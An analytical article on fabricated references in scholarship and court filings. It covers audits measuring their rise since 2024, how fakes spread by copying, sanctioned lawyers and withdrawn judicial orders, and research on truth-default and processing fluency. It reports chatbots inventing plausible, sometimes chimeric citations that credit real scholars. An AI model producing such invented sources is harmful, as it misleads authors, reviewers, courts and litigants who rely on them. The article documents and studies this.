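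On arXiv, authors named in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match a real author's profile. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in comparable genuine references. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that has seen some names far more often than others. These figures don't show whether familiar names also make readers more trusting. Papers containing invented references tended to come from less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, and may have been less able to spot a title that didn't belong.

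CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a surgery article that Maxim Topaz and colleagues found during an audit for *The Lancet*. They checked 30 of the article's references, and 60% were fabricated. Each fake fitted the article's narrow topic, a way of rerouting urine after surgery, and credited real urologists with work from 2023 or 2024.

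In *Testing Our Foundations*, a study of computing education written for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) found several fake references that credit people in their own field. One has the real title, conference and DOI of "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", but lists its authors as David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox, who are all prominent in the field but did not write it. Another credits a non-existent study of beginners' programming mistakes to "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly". Andrew Luxton-Reilly is one of Denny's co-authors.

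According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, at least nine of the 31 references in an editorial by a higher-education journal's editors were faulty, and some credited real scholars with articles they had not written.

### How common they are

Besides the audits by Zhao, Topaz and Denny, two others cover computer-science conferences. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined AI and security papers and surveyed researchers about their checking habits. Sakai and colleagues examined papers on language processing.

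| Audit | Papers | What counts as a fake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million in four archives, 2020–2025 | Rise in unmatched titles above the earlier level | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million biomedical, January 2023 to February 2026 | Identifier does not fit the reference, and no database has the title | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers |
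| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 in AI and security, 2020–2025 | Title untraceable or clearly wrong | 739 references in 604 papers |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 in language processing, 2024–2025 | No such paper, or at least two key details wrong | 295 papers |
| Denny and colleagues | 5,225 in computing education, 2021–2026 | No valid record, and details that are provably false | 30 references in 14 papers |

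In all five, most of the increase came after mid-2024. Sakai and colleagues found 20 affected papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, or 2.59% of that year's papers. Denny and colleagues confirmed no fabricated references from before 2025, and the count at their largest conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

The studies agree much less on how common fabricated references are. Zhao and colleagues and Topaz and colleagues both looked at PubMed Central. Papers in Zhao's sample have about 51 references each, so Zhao's rate of 0.27% in August 2025 equals nearly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the 51.3 per 10,000 papers that Topaz and colleagues found in the last quarter of that year.

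Much of the gap probably comes from the references Topaz and colleagues left out. They checked only the 97.1 million references, out of 125.6 million, that had a PubMed identifier, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). Invented references are presumably less likely than real ones to have an identifier, so the audit may have missed many of them. The team estimated that 91% of the references it classed as fabricated really were, but did not estimate how many it missed. Zhao's figure could be too high for the reasons above, so the true rate is probably somewhere between the two. Whatever the true rate, the share of affected papers in the Topaz audit rose steeply, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

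Xu and colleagues' results show how much of the problem predates chatbots. Between 2020 and 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers had at least one invalid citation. For instance, a 2022 security paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper, but it does not appear in the conference's complete proceedings. In 2025 the rate rose to 1.61%. Subtracting the earlier average, as Zhao and colleagues would, leaves 0.72%, or about 105 of the 14,607 papers from that year.

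Estimates vary even for a single conference. The 53 papers GPTZero flagged are about 1% of those it scanned from NeurIPS 2025. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites an estimate by Mark Russinovich and colleagues that roughly 5% of 2025 papers from NeurIPS and the USENIX Security conference had at least two likely fabricated references.

All of these rates are far below those found when someone simply asks a model for references. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 papers in each of 40 areas of computer science. Of the 331,809 citations they could read, 50.3% were invalid. The invalid share ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with GPT-5 at 50.92%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Citations to recent papers were the least reliable, with almost 99% of those dated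 2025 invalid, compared with about 28% of those dated 2000. The models could have seen little from 2025 in training.

Turning on web search made no consistent difference in this test. But Xu and colleagues reached the models through an outside service, which may not have activated the developers' own search tools. They also demanded a fixed number of references, which makes it hard for a model to stop when it runs out of real ones. An author who takes only a few references from a chatbot and discards the odd-looking ones will publish far fewer fakes.

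### How 17% became 0.14%

In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to a source. A reader asked how this figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the errors. İlter rechecked the data and in November published a corrected rate of 0.14%.

The original software extracted the references from PDFs, a process that often loses the spaces between words. When a web address followed a valid DOI, the two merged into one string that didn't open anything, and the software recorded the identifier as invented. It also mistook pieces of tables and captions for references, and it extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

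For the second attempt, İlter took the references from the authors' source files. Software verified most of them, and İlter reviewed 326 doubtful ones. Of 9,012 scholarly references that could be checked, 13 were fabricated.

The first version of the audit classed 939 citations as phantoms, but none of them was among the 13 fakes. At least 652 of the 939 were correct references to real works, and 208 matched no reference in the papers. Nine of the 13 fakes were in papers from which the first version had extracted nothing.

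An error this large is possible because genuine references outnumber fakes by about 700 to one in this sample. The share of references that a checker flags is:

(fabricated share × share of fakes caught) + (genuine share × false-alarm rate)

Suppose 14 of 10,000 references are fake, and a checker catches every fake but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine references. It would flag the 14 fakes and about 100 genuine references. An audit that counted every flag as a fabrication would report a rate of 1.14%, about eight times the true rate of 0.14%.

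The tools people can use raise far more false alarms than that. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of which were faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the faulty references. The test drew on only three documents, so the exact rates don't mean much.

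This is why the conference audits relied on people for the final decision. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 citations, and 16 assistants spent about a month checking them and found that only 739 were invalid. Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 fakes among 464 candidates. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fake in one in ten of 2,950 suspicious papers.

İlter's new figure of 0.14% is uncertain too. The stated margin, 0.08% to 0.25%, treats the references as independent, but 11 of the 13 fakes come from two papers. Without those two, the rate would be about 0.02%. İlter also prepared the verdicts with Claude's help, and no second person checked them independently. The figure is therefore compatible with Zhao and colleagues' higher estimate for arXiv.

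Nine of İlter's 13 were chimeric references. One credits "ContrastiveMix" to Lin, Chen and Liu at a 2024 conference, but the real ContrastiveMix was by Do, Lee and Hwang and dealt with a different problem. İlter tried to detect such cases by automatically comparing authors, but this caught only two of the nine. Five had titles so altered that the search no longer found the real work.

In Denny and colleagues' study, 17 of the 30 fakes combined a real title with at least some false authors, and the other 13 matched no publication. These proportions are well above Ansari's 27%, but they depend on how each author searched. Denny and colleagues deliberately looked for real titles with the wrong authors. All 17 of those references would pass a search by title alone, such as Zhao's or Xu's.

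### Copying from paper to paper

Once a false reference is in a draft, it usually stays there. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journal publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. At the time of Topaz and colleagues' audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references...* Other articles had already cited some of the fabricated references.

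Errors in references can spread without a chatbot, because authors often copy references from other papers or from websites. Xu and colleagues found the title "AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift" in 16 conference papers. The real paper is called "AugMix: A simple data processing method to improve robustness and uncertainty". They traced the wrong version to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that many conferences use for peer review.

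Wholly invented papers can spread in the same way. Sakai and colleagues found one on "distraction-based attack prompts" listed in Google Scholar, supposedly from a 2024 conference, and at least two papers cite it. Ansari traced one of the 100 NeurIPS citations, a supposed 2022 paper called "Neuralrgb-d", to an earlier preprint whose authors had since corrected it. Ansari suspects that a language model learned the citation from the preprint, although a person could also have copied it. Because people can copy fabricated references, Sakai and colleagues argue that including one does not prove the author used AI, and they oppose automatic penalties.

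Copying also makes a fake harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues accept a reference as real if Google Scholar consistently shows several papers citing the same title, so they don't count a fake as fabricated if enough authors have copied it.

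## The presumption that cited sources exist

A fabricated citation can get into print because readers looked at it and found it convincing, or because nobody looked at it. These cases need different remedies, since teaching people to recognise fakes doesn't help if nobody reads the reference list.

Looking, in this sense, means reading a citation closely enough to form an opinion of it, without necessarily searching for the source.

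### Fooled, or never looked

If appearance determines which fake citations go unnoticed, those should look more credible than the ones readers catch, since impossible dates and odd names would give a fake away. If nobody looks at the citations, a clumsy fake should go unnoticed as often as a polished one. Detection would then depend on how long the list is, how busy the reader is, and whether anyone has a motive to attack the document.

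The references to "Firstname Lastname" that passed review at NeurIPS suggest that nobody checked them. Sakai and colleagues show similar giveaways in accepted papers on language processing. One reference lists the authors as "Y. Zhang and Others". Another, in a paper from a late-2025 conference, describes a preprint as "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024", although that meeting had taken place almost a year earlier.

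A few examples can't show how often reviewers check citations, though. If authors and reviewers caught 95% of placeholder names and 20% of polished fakes, appearance would matter a great deal, but a few placeholders would still reach print. Nobody knows the real rates, because most journals and conferences keep rejected papers and earlier drafts private.

The answer may also differ between readers of the same document. An author who pastes a reference from a chatbot has at least seen it, so its appearance may have helped convince them. A reviewer comes across it as one entry in a long list. The median paper in Sakai and colleagues' collection has 39 references, and looking them all up at five minutes each would take more than three hours.

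### Truth-default theory

The best-known account of why people don't question what they read comes from research on lying. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, starts from the premise that people believe others unless something makes them suspicious. In this default state, the thought that a message might be false "does not even come to mind", which is a stronger claim than that people lean towards belief.

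The next premise is that certain things can trigger suspicion. Levine's 2014 article on the theory lists five: an apparent motive to lie, a dishonest manner, a message that contradicts itself, a message that conflicts with what the listener knows, and a warning from someone else.

Levine also considers the default sensible, because communication could not work without it and most people are honest most of the time. In *When to believe lies*, Levine writes that having to assess every piece of incoming information would be "an unthinkable burden".

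Fabricated citations rarely set off any of the five triggers. A colleague has no obvious reason to invent a source for an uncontroversial point. A printed reference has no demeanor for the reader to judge, and it is usually too short to contradict itself. It is more likely to conflict with what the reader already knows, but only a specialist will find a title surprising. The remaining trigger is a warning from someone else, which is how the judge in *Mata* learned of the fakes.

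The theory is about deception, but many people who submit fabricated citations are not lying. A reader can correctly judge such an author to be honest and still be wrong to trust the citation. This used to matter less, because honest authors had normally seen the papers they cited, or had at least seen someone else cite them. An honest author who takes references from a chatbot may have done neither.

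### Why believing everything scores well

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people watch or listen to speakers and judge who is lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from more than 24,000 participants in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). Participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies.

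Knowing that some speakers were lying should have stopped these participants from believing by default, but they still leaned towards belief. Levine found the same in his first experiment, in 1990, even among the participants he had made most suspicious. He initially attributed this tendency to lazy thinking and later came to see it as useful.

Experiments of this kind usually present as many lies as truths, which is nothing like ordinary life. Hee Sun Park and Levine, in *A Probability Model of Accuracy in Deception Detection Experiments* (2001), showed how the mixture affects the score:

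accuracy = (share honest × share of honest messages accepted) + (share false × share of false messages rejected)

Take an imaginary reader who accepts 75% of genuine citations and 65% of fakes. The table compares this reader with someone who accepts everything.

| Share of citations that are genuine | Accuracy of the imaginary reader | Accuracy of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
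| 90% | 71% | 90% |
| 99% | 75% | 99% |
| 99.86% | 75% | 99.86% |

The reader's accuracy rises from 55% to 75% because the share of genuine citations rises, not because the reader becomes more skilled. In every row, the reader still accepts 65% of the fakes. Once more than about 58% of citations are genuine, accepting all of them is more accurate than relying on this reader's judgment, and the real share is far higher. The last row uses İlter's corrected rate for surveys of language models, where 0.14% of references were fabricated.

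Accuracy is a poor measure of what a judge or an editor wants, because a needless doubt and an accepted fake count equally against it. A better rule compares costs. A check is worth making when

probability of a fake × cost of missing it > cost of checking

Suppose a lookup takes two minutes and always exposes a fake. If 0.14% of references are fake, looking one up saves time on average only if missing a fake would waste more than about 24 hours of work. At the 6.57% rate that Liu and colleagues measured for legal citations from the free ChatGPT, the threshold drops to about 30 minutes. If half the references are fake, as in Xu and colleagues' test of 13 models, it is four minutes.

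It makes sense to presume that the sources in a published reference list exist, but not those in a chatbot's answer. But the two look alike once an author has pasted the chatbot's references into a manuscript. The reviewer also has less reason than the author to check them, since a missed fake mostly harms people other than the reviewer.

### Does understanding mean believing?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, whom Levine names as an influence, made the stronger claim in *How Mental Systems Believe* (1991) that people cannot understand a statement without first believing it, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. He credited this view to Spinoza and contrasted it with Descartes' view that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it.

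In a 1990 experiment, Gilbert and two colleagues taught people supposed Hopi words with statements such as "A monishna is a star". After each statement, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone then sounded, and participants had to press a button. These interruptions made them more likely to remember false statements as true, but not true ones as false. This is what one would expect if they had believed every statement at first and then lacked the time to reject the false ones.

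In *Believe It or Not* (2005), Hasson, Simmons and Todorov objected that participants had little to remember, because learning that a monishna is not a star tells you almost nothing. When the researchers used statements that are informative even if false, the interruptions no longer had this effect. In *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read* (2009), Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann found that people reject false statements quickly and easily when they have relevant knowledge.

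Levine's weaker claim does not require belief to be automatic, but it is hard to test, because asking people whether a message is honest prompts them to doubt it. Clare and Levine tried to avoid this in *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019) by asking people what they were thinking, without mentioning deception, and few brought up honesty. Critics also doubt that people have a fixed default, arguing that people who can't tell whether a message is honest guess from the context, and would lean towards disbelief where they expect lies. Levine replies that he has never seen people lean towards disbelief in his own data.

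This dispute makes little practical difference for citations. A reader can quickly reject a statement that conflicts with what they know, but hardly anyone knows every case or article in their field. More time to think helps only if the reader spends it looking up the source.

### What reviewers say they do

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers, mostly in AI and computer security, and kept 94 valid responses. Thirty respondents answered the questions on reviewing. Seven said they check the reference list carefully, 18 skim it, and five don't check it. Xu and colleagues combine the last two groups to report that 76.7% of reviewers do not check references thoroughly. With only 30 respondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%.

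Twenty-eight of the 30 reviewers also said they look for important work that is missing from the reference list, but only ten said they look at whether the cited papers exist. A reviewer who is looking for missing work can read the whole list with some care and still pass a fake. An invented title on the right topic might even reassure them. Two reviewers said they often click on a DOI to see whether the paper exists, 13 said they do so occasionally, and 15 said rarely or never.

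Twenty-four of the 30, or 80%, had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. This sounds like blind trust, but some of them may never have had a fake in front of them. Xu and colleagues found invalid citations in 1.61% of the 2025 conference papers they examined. At that rate, someone who had reviewed 20 papers would have only about a 28% chance of having met one. (The rate among submissions may be higher, since the 1.61% covers only accepted papers.)

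Seventy-two of the 94 respondents called invented citations a major problem or a critical crisis, and 31 of the 75 who use AI said they encountered them often or very often when asking a chatbot for references. But 86 of the 94 held authors primarily responsible for accuracy. This fits truth-default theory only loosely, because many reviewers seem to know that fake citations exist but regard catching them as somebody else's job.

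Surveys like this tend to make people look more careful than they are. Sixty-five of the 75 AI users said they always verify a perfect-looking reference from an AI tool, yet 39 of all 94 respondents admitted copying reference data from the internet without checking it. Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents overstated their diligence. The researchers recruited through social media and by emailing conference reviewers and authors, so people who cared about the subject may also have been more likely to reply.

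Evidence from arXiv is consistent with the survey. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted there get past the moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. Fabricated references were 4.5 times as common in rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones, probably because papers with fake references tend to have other faults that the moderators noticed.

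### Citing without reading, before chatbots

Researchers were relying on unchecked references long before language models existed. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury estimated in *Read Before You Cite!* (2003) that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. They based the estimate on misprints in citations of a physics paper. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

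It is unlikely that 78 people independently made the same slip in a page number. Most of them must have copied it. Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed that a share R of citers consult the original, that the rest copy the reference from an earlier paper, and that new misprints are rare. Copying then multiplies old misprints until

R ≈ number of different misprints ÷ total number of misprints = 45 ÷ 196 ≈ 0.23

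The estimate measures copying, but people who copy a reference may still have read the paper. A physicist could read the article carefully and then take the reference from a colleague's list to save typing. The estimate is therefore better treated as a lower bound on how many citers had read the paper. The method would be even less reliable today, because 61 of the 84 authors who answered Xu and colleagues' question get their reference data from Google Scholar's "Cite" button.

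Citations to a publication that doesn't exist are a more direct sign that people cite work they haven't read. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, discusses one such publication that had gathered 43 citations in Google Scholar. Its supposed authors had written on similar topics. Tay uses the case to argue that such references are older than language models.

Lawyers also copy citations. Above the Law's *Lawyers Can Innocently Cite To Nonexistent Authorities* describes the temptation to paste a good summary of the law from a judge's decision into a brief, along with its supporting citation. If the citation is wrong, the lawyer repeats the error without inventing anything.

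### Lawyers who sign and judges who rely on them

Courts divide the work of checking much as journals do. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims. Professional rules also forbid lawyers to knowingly make false statements of law to a judge. Judges rely on this candour and expect the opposing side to expose any false or unsupported claims that get through.

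In December 2025, Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi could not find six cases cited in a contract dispute between Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, and the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi. The citations appeared in three filings, two from the city and one from Withers. Her *Order to Show Cause* (2025) required the lawyers to bring two copies of each case to a hearing. One of the six, *Buckner v. Walker*, had a docket number containing "SA", the initials that mark Aycock's own cases.

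On each side, an out-of-state lawyer drafted the filings with AI, and a local lawyer's signature also appeared on them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* (2026), the city's local lawyer, Mark McClinton, never saw the filings before his colleague submitted them. Withers's local lawyer, Shauncey Ridgeway, discussed the drafts with her colleague but did not review the citations. The appearance of the citations therefore cannot explain why these two lawyers missed the fakes. Nothing in Aycock's orders suggests that either side noticed the other's fakes.

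Kathryn Williams, who wrote the city's filings, argued that the legal points in them were correct even though the cases were not real. Aycock gave her no credit for this. Her argument may still help explain why fake citations go unnoticed, because a reader who already agrees with a legal point has little reason to look up the case cited for it.

Kathleen Wilson, who drafted Withers' filing, said she had not known that AI could invent cases, and Aycock did not believe her. In March 2026, two months after apologising at the hearing, Wilson filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited more non-existent cases and statutes. A summons from a federal judge is a very strong trigger for suspicion, so truth-default theory does not easily explain the later filings. Habit or a willingness to take the risk seems more likely.

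In June 2026 Aycock fined all four lawyers, removed them from the case and barred Williams and Wilson from her court for two years.

Judges can pass on fabricated citations in their own orders. In Georgia, trial judges often sign orders that the winning side has drafted. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because it relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. When the wife pointed out the fakes on appeal, the lawyer responded with a brief containing 11 more citations that were either invented or irrelevant. The court fined the lawyer $2,500.

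Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in July 2025 after a company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in it. The cases it cited were real, so the citations were not fabricated, but the opinion misstated some of the outcomes and attributed quotations to the cases that they did not contain. Neals later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission and that the draft had gone out before the usual citation check.

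That same month, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law on diversity programmes in schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record, and quoted phrases that are not in the law. Wingate said that a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on an early draft, and that the draft had skipped his chambers' normal review.

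The state's lawyers reported errors within two days, and Wingate replaced the order. The lawyers could have spotted the wrong plaintiffs without looking anything up, because they knew who was suing their clients. But the corrected order still cited a Fourth Circuit case that does not exist, and an invented precedent doesn't contradict anything a reader already knows. The news site Mississippi Today questioned that citation the same month. In October 2026 the federal appeals court vacated a later injunction by Wingate against the law and sent the case to another judge, pointing to the false citation among other errors.

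Neals and Wingate both said the draft had bypassed their review procedures, which might have caught the mistakes. In all three cases, the losing party or its lawyers then did the checking. They had a strong motive to look, which a reviewer of a routine paper lacks.

### Sorting real from invented by eye

None of this shows how well people would spot fake references if they were looking for them. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, in which specialists would be told that a list mixes real and invented references and asked to pick out the fakes without searching.

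The nearest equivalent concerns scientific abstracts. In *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts with detectors and blinded human reviewers* (2023), Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write medical abstracts from the titles of real papers and mixed them with real ones. Reviewers who knew that some abstracts were generated identified 68% of those and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones.

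That is well above chance, but published reference lists contain so few fakes that most of the references readers suspected at these success rates would be genuine, as with automatic checkers. At the rate of fakes Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv, fewer than one in 50 suspected references would be fake. Readers would probably do worse with citations, because they would have only a line or two to judge instead of a whole paragraph. Sakai and colleagues think that only reviewers who work very close to the cited subject would notice most fakes.

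An experiment could also show how much of the problem comes from reviewers not looking for fake citations. Researchers would give one group a list of references with a warning that some may be fake, and ask another group only to review a manuscript that ends with the same references. If the warned group caught most of the fakes and the other group almost none, inattention would be the main cause. If both groups missed most of them, the fakes would be good enough to fool people who are looking for them.

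## Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Peter LoDuca, who signed the filings in *Mata*, read the brief for "a flow" and found nothing that worried him. Psychologists have studied for almost fifty years whether text that reads smoothly also seems truer. They call the felt ease of reading, recognising or understanding something "processing fluency". If this ease makes statements more believable, it could help explain why someone who does look at a fabricated citation accepts it. But the classic experiments used trivia, so applying their results to citations takes some guesswork.

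### Where the feeling comes from

*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz et al., 2021), a review of hundreds of experiments, lists several things that make text easy to read: visual clarity, earlier exposure, simple wording, names the reader can pronounce, and content that is coherent or fits its context. Ease also depends on the reader. A specialist finds a dense title easy, and a name that is simple in one language may be hard for speakers of another. Even frowning while reading makes the material seem harder.

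All of these produce much the same feeling, and people notice the feeling more readily than its cause. They then explain it with whatever theory the task brings to mind. In memory experiments, participants who saw a new word unusually clearly often thought they had seen it before. When they had seen a word before, they often thought it was on the screen more clearly or for longer. Familiar words and clear words are both easier to read, so each guess followed a sound general rule, but participants applied the wrong one.

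Judgments of truth are thought to work in the same way. When a statement reads easily and the reader doesn't know why, considering whether it is true makes truth the obvious explanation. A feeling of ease or difficulty loses its influence if the reader notices another cause, such as a badly printed page. Schwarz also reports that people rely on such feelings more when they are busy or have little at stake, as may well be true of a peer reviewer near the end of a long reference list. Most of that evidence, however, comes from tasks in which people recall examples.

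### Print contrast

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz varied only the colour of statements to test whether ease of reading affects how true they seem. They showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stood out well, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students more often called a statement true when its colour stood out.

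The difference was tiny, about 0.13 standard deviations. Psychologists write this measure as *d* or *g*, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Later experiments with print contrast produced effects ranging from almost zero to more than one standard deviation, which is a reason to be cautious about the average.

Aktepe and Heck (2024), in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, ran two online studies in which participants read statements in high-contrast colours faster but were no more likely to judge them true. After pooling their results with the published ones, they concluded that the effect of colour contrast on truth judgments may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

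A related finding also shrank when it was retested. An earlier study reported that people believe trivia more when the wording is concrete rather than abstract. Henderson repeated it as a registered report, in which the journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. The two experiments found effects of 0.08 and 0.11, both too small to distinguish from zero.

### Repetition

The evidence on repetition is much stronger. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate plausible statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true) on three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared every time, and the rest were new. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the new ones stayed about the same.

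In *The truth about the truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies of this kind and measured the effect in two ways. Truth ratings of the same statement rose by 0.39 standard deviations between the first and second encounter. Repeated statements were rated about 0.5 standard deviations higher than new ones in the same session.

Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, which inflates averages like these. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, cite a review in which 96% of studies reported a significant result. They combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants, corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, and still found a difference of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Repetition increased belief in false statements about as much as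 in true ones. Results varied widely between studies, and the effect was weaker for news headlines, at 0.17.

For anyone handling citations, the most useful result is that repetition raised belief less when participants had to judge the truth of each statement the first time they read it. The effect was then only 0.10, which is not clearly different from zero, compared with 0.47 when they merely read the statements at first. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference.

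Repetition can make a false statement more believable even to people who know the correct answer. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and three colleagues showed participants statements such as one that calls the short pleated skirt worn by Scots a sari. Participants were more inclined to believe such a statement when they saw it again, including those who could name the kilt when asked directly. Fazio's group proposed that people consult their knowledge only when they are not already relying on fluency. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) re-examines that model.

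*The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect* also found that repeated claims seemed more accurate, even to participants who had relevant knowledge, and that a prompt meant to motivate them did not help. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) found the effect even when claims conflicted with participants' views. However, someone can find the sari statement slightly less absurd the second time and still reject it, and Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible claims more believable.

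Usually, the author who pasted in a fabricated citation is the one who keeps seeing it. Even a careful author may reread it in every draft, and by the fifth it can feel like a paper they know. If repetition affects citations as it affects trivia statements, the best time to check whether a source exists is when the chatbot first supplies it, because the author will find it harder to doubt later.

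### Names that are easy to say

Some research comes closer to the form of a citation, which puts a name next to a claim. Newman, Sanson and colleagues (2014), in *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*, combined real first names and surnames from 18 countries and asked students how easy each combination was to pronounce. They paired easy and difficult names from the same region, such as Andrian Babeshko and Yevgeny Dherzhinsky. The easy and difficult names had about the same number of syllables.

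Next, 105 students read claims that supposedly came from international students, some of whom had got their facts wrong. A name appeared for two seconds ("Andrian Babeshko said:"), followed by a claim such as "Turtles are deaf". Participants judged 55% of the claims true when the name was easy to pronounce and 50% when it was difficult. For false claims alone, the figures were 49% and 45%. The overall effect, calculated from the test statistic, was about 0.28 standard deviations.

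Newman and colleagues argue that easy names raised belief, because 55% is above a baseline of 52.34%. But that baseline is how often people in an earlier test answered correctly, not how often they answered "true", so it can't show whether easy names raised belief or difficult names lowered it. If difficult names lowered it, the main effect on citations would be that readers doubt real scholars whose names they find hard to pronounce, and a fake credited to John Smith would merely avoid that doubt.

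There is less evidence on names than on repetition. Newman and colleagues confirmed in three smaller experiments that people with easier names seem more familiar, less risky and less dangerous, which agrees with earlier work by another group. They ran only one experiment on whether easier names make claims seem more true. *Make It Short and Easy* (2017) offers indirect support from online selling, where people trust sellers with simple usernames more, even after taking the sellers' reputations into account.

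### When ease is good evidence

Trusting what feels familiar is not necessarily foolish. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, defend it with Bayes' theorem, which gives the chance that a fluent statement is true:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

They consider only statements a person has already encountered, and assume that encountering a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false. The formula then reduces to P(true), the share of encountered statements that are true. If that share is 90%, then 90% of the fluent statements are true, and believing them is usually right.

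This defence is weaker than it appears. On these assumptions, fluent statements are no more likely to be true than the other statements the person has met, so fluency does not help the person tell true from false. Someone who trusts fluent statements is usually right only because most of the statements they meet are true, just as a reader who accepts every reference in a journal is usually right because most of the references are real.

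Reber and Unkelbach have a better argument for why true statements might be more fluent. The Cheops pyramid has one correct height and many possible wrong ones, so people should hear the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which giving repeated statements more credence improves accuracy if their source is credible but sometimes makes errors.

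A specialist who remembers seeing an exact title many times has decent evidence that the article exists, because a much-cited article appears under the same title in hundreds of reference lists, while most fakes appear once. The evidence is not conclusive, since copying can make a false title familiar too, as with AugMix.

The argument fails when only the parts are familiar. "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments", one of the fakes in the NeurIPS papers, consists entirely of stock phrases that researchers in the area will have read many times. The title as a whole is new, but a reader may not be able to tell where the familiarity comes from. Reber and Unkelbach compare this confusion to a well-known memory experiment in which people study words such as "bed", "dream" and "snooze" and later claim to have seen "sleep", which was not on the list. Similarly,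 when a language model writes the most typical title for a topic, readers may think they have seen it before because they have seen so many related titles.

How much such partial familiarity affects belief is uncertain, and Reber and Unkelbach say that research on it is lacking. Ye and colleagues found that repetition also increases belief when the second version is reworded, but those statements kept their meaning, whereas an invented title uses familiar words to describe a study that nobody has done.

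### Learning to distrust ease

People can learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Unkelbach first had participants judge obviously true or false statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and told them after each one whether they were right. For some participants, all the false statements were in easy-to-read colours and all the true ones in faint colours. When these participants then judged statements they didn't know to be true or false, they believed the faint ones more often.

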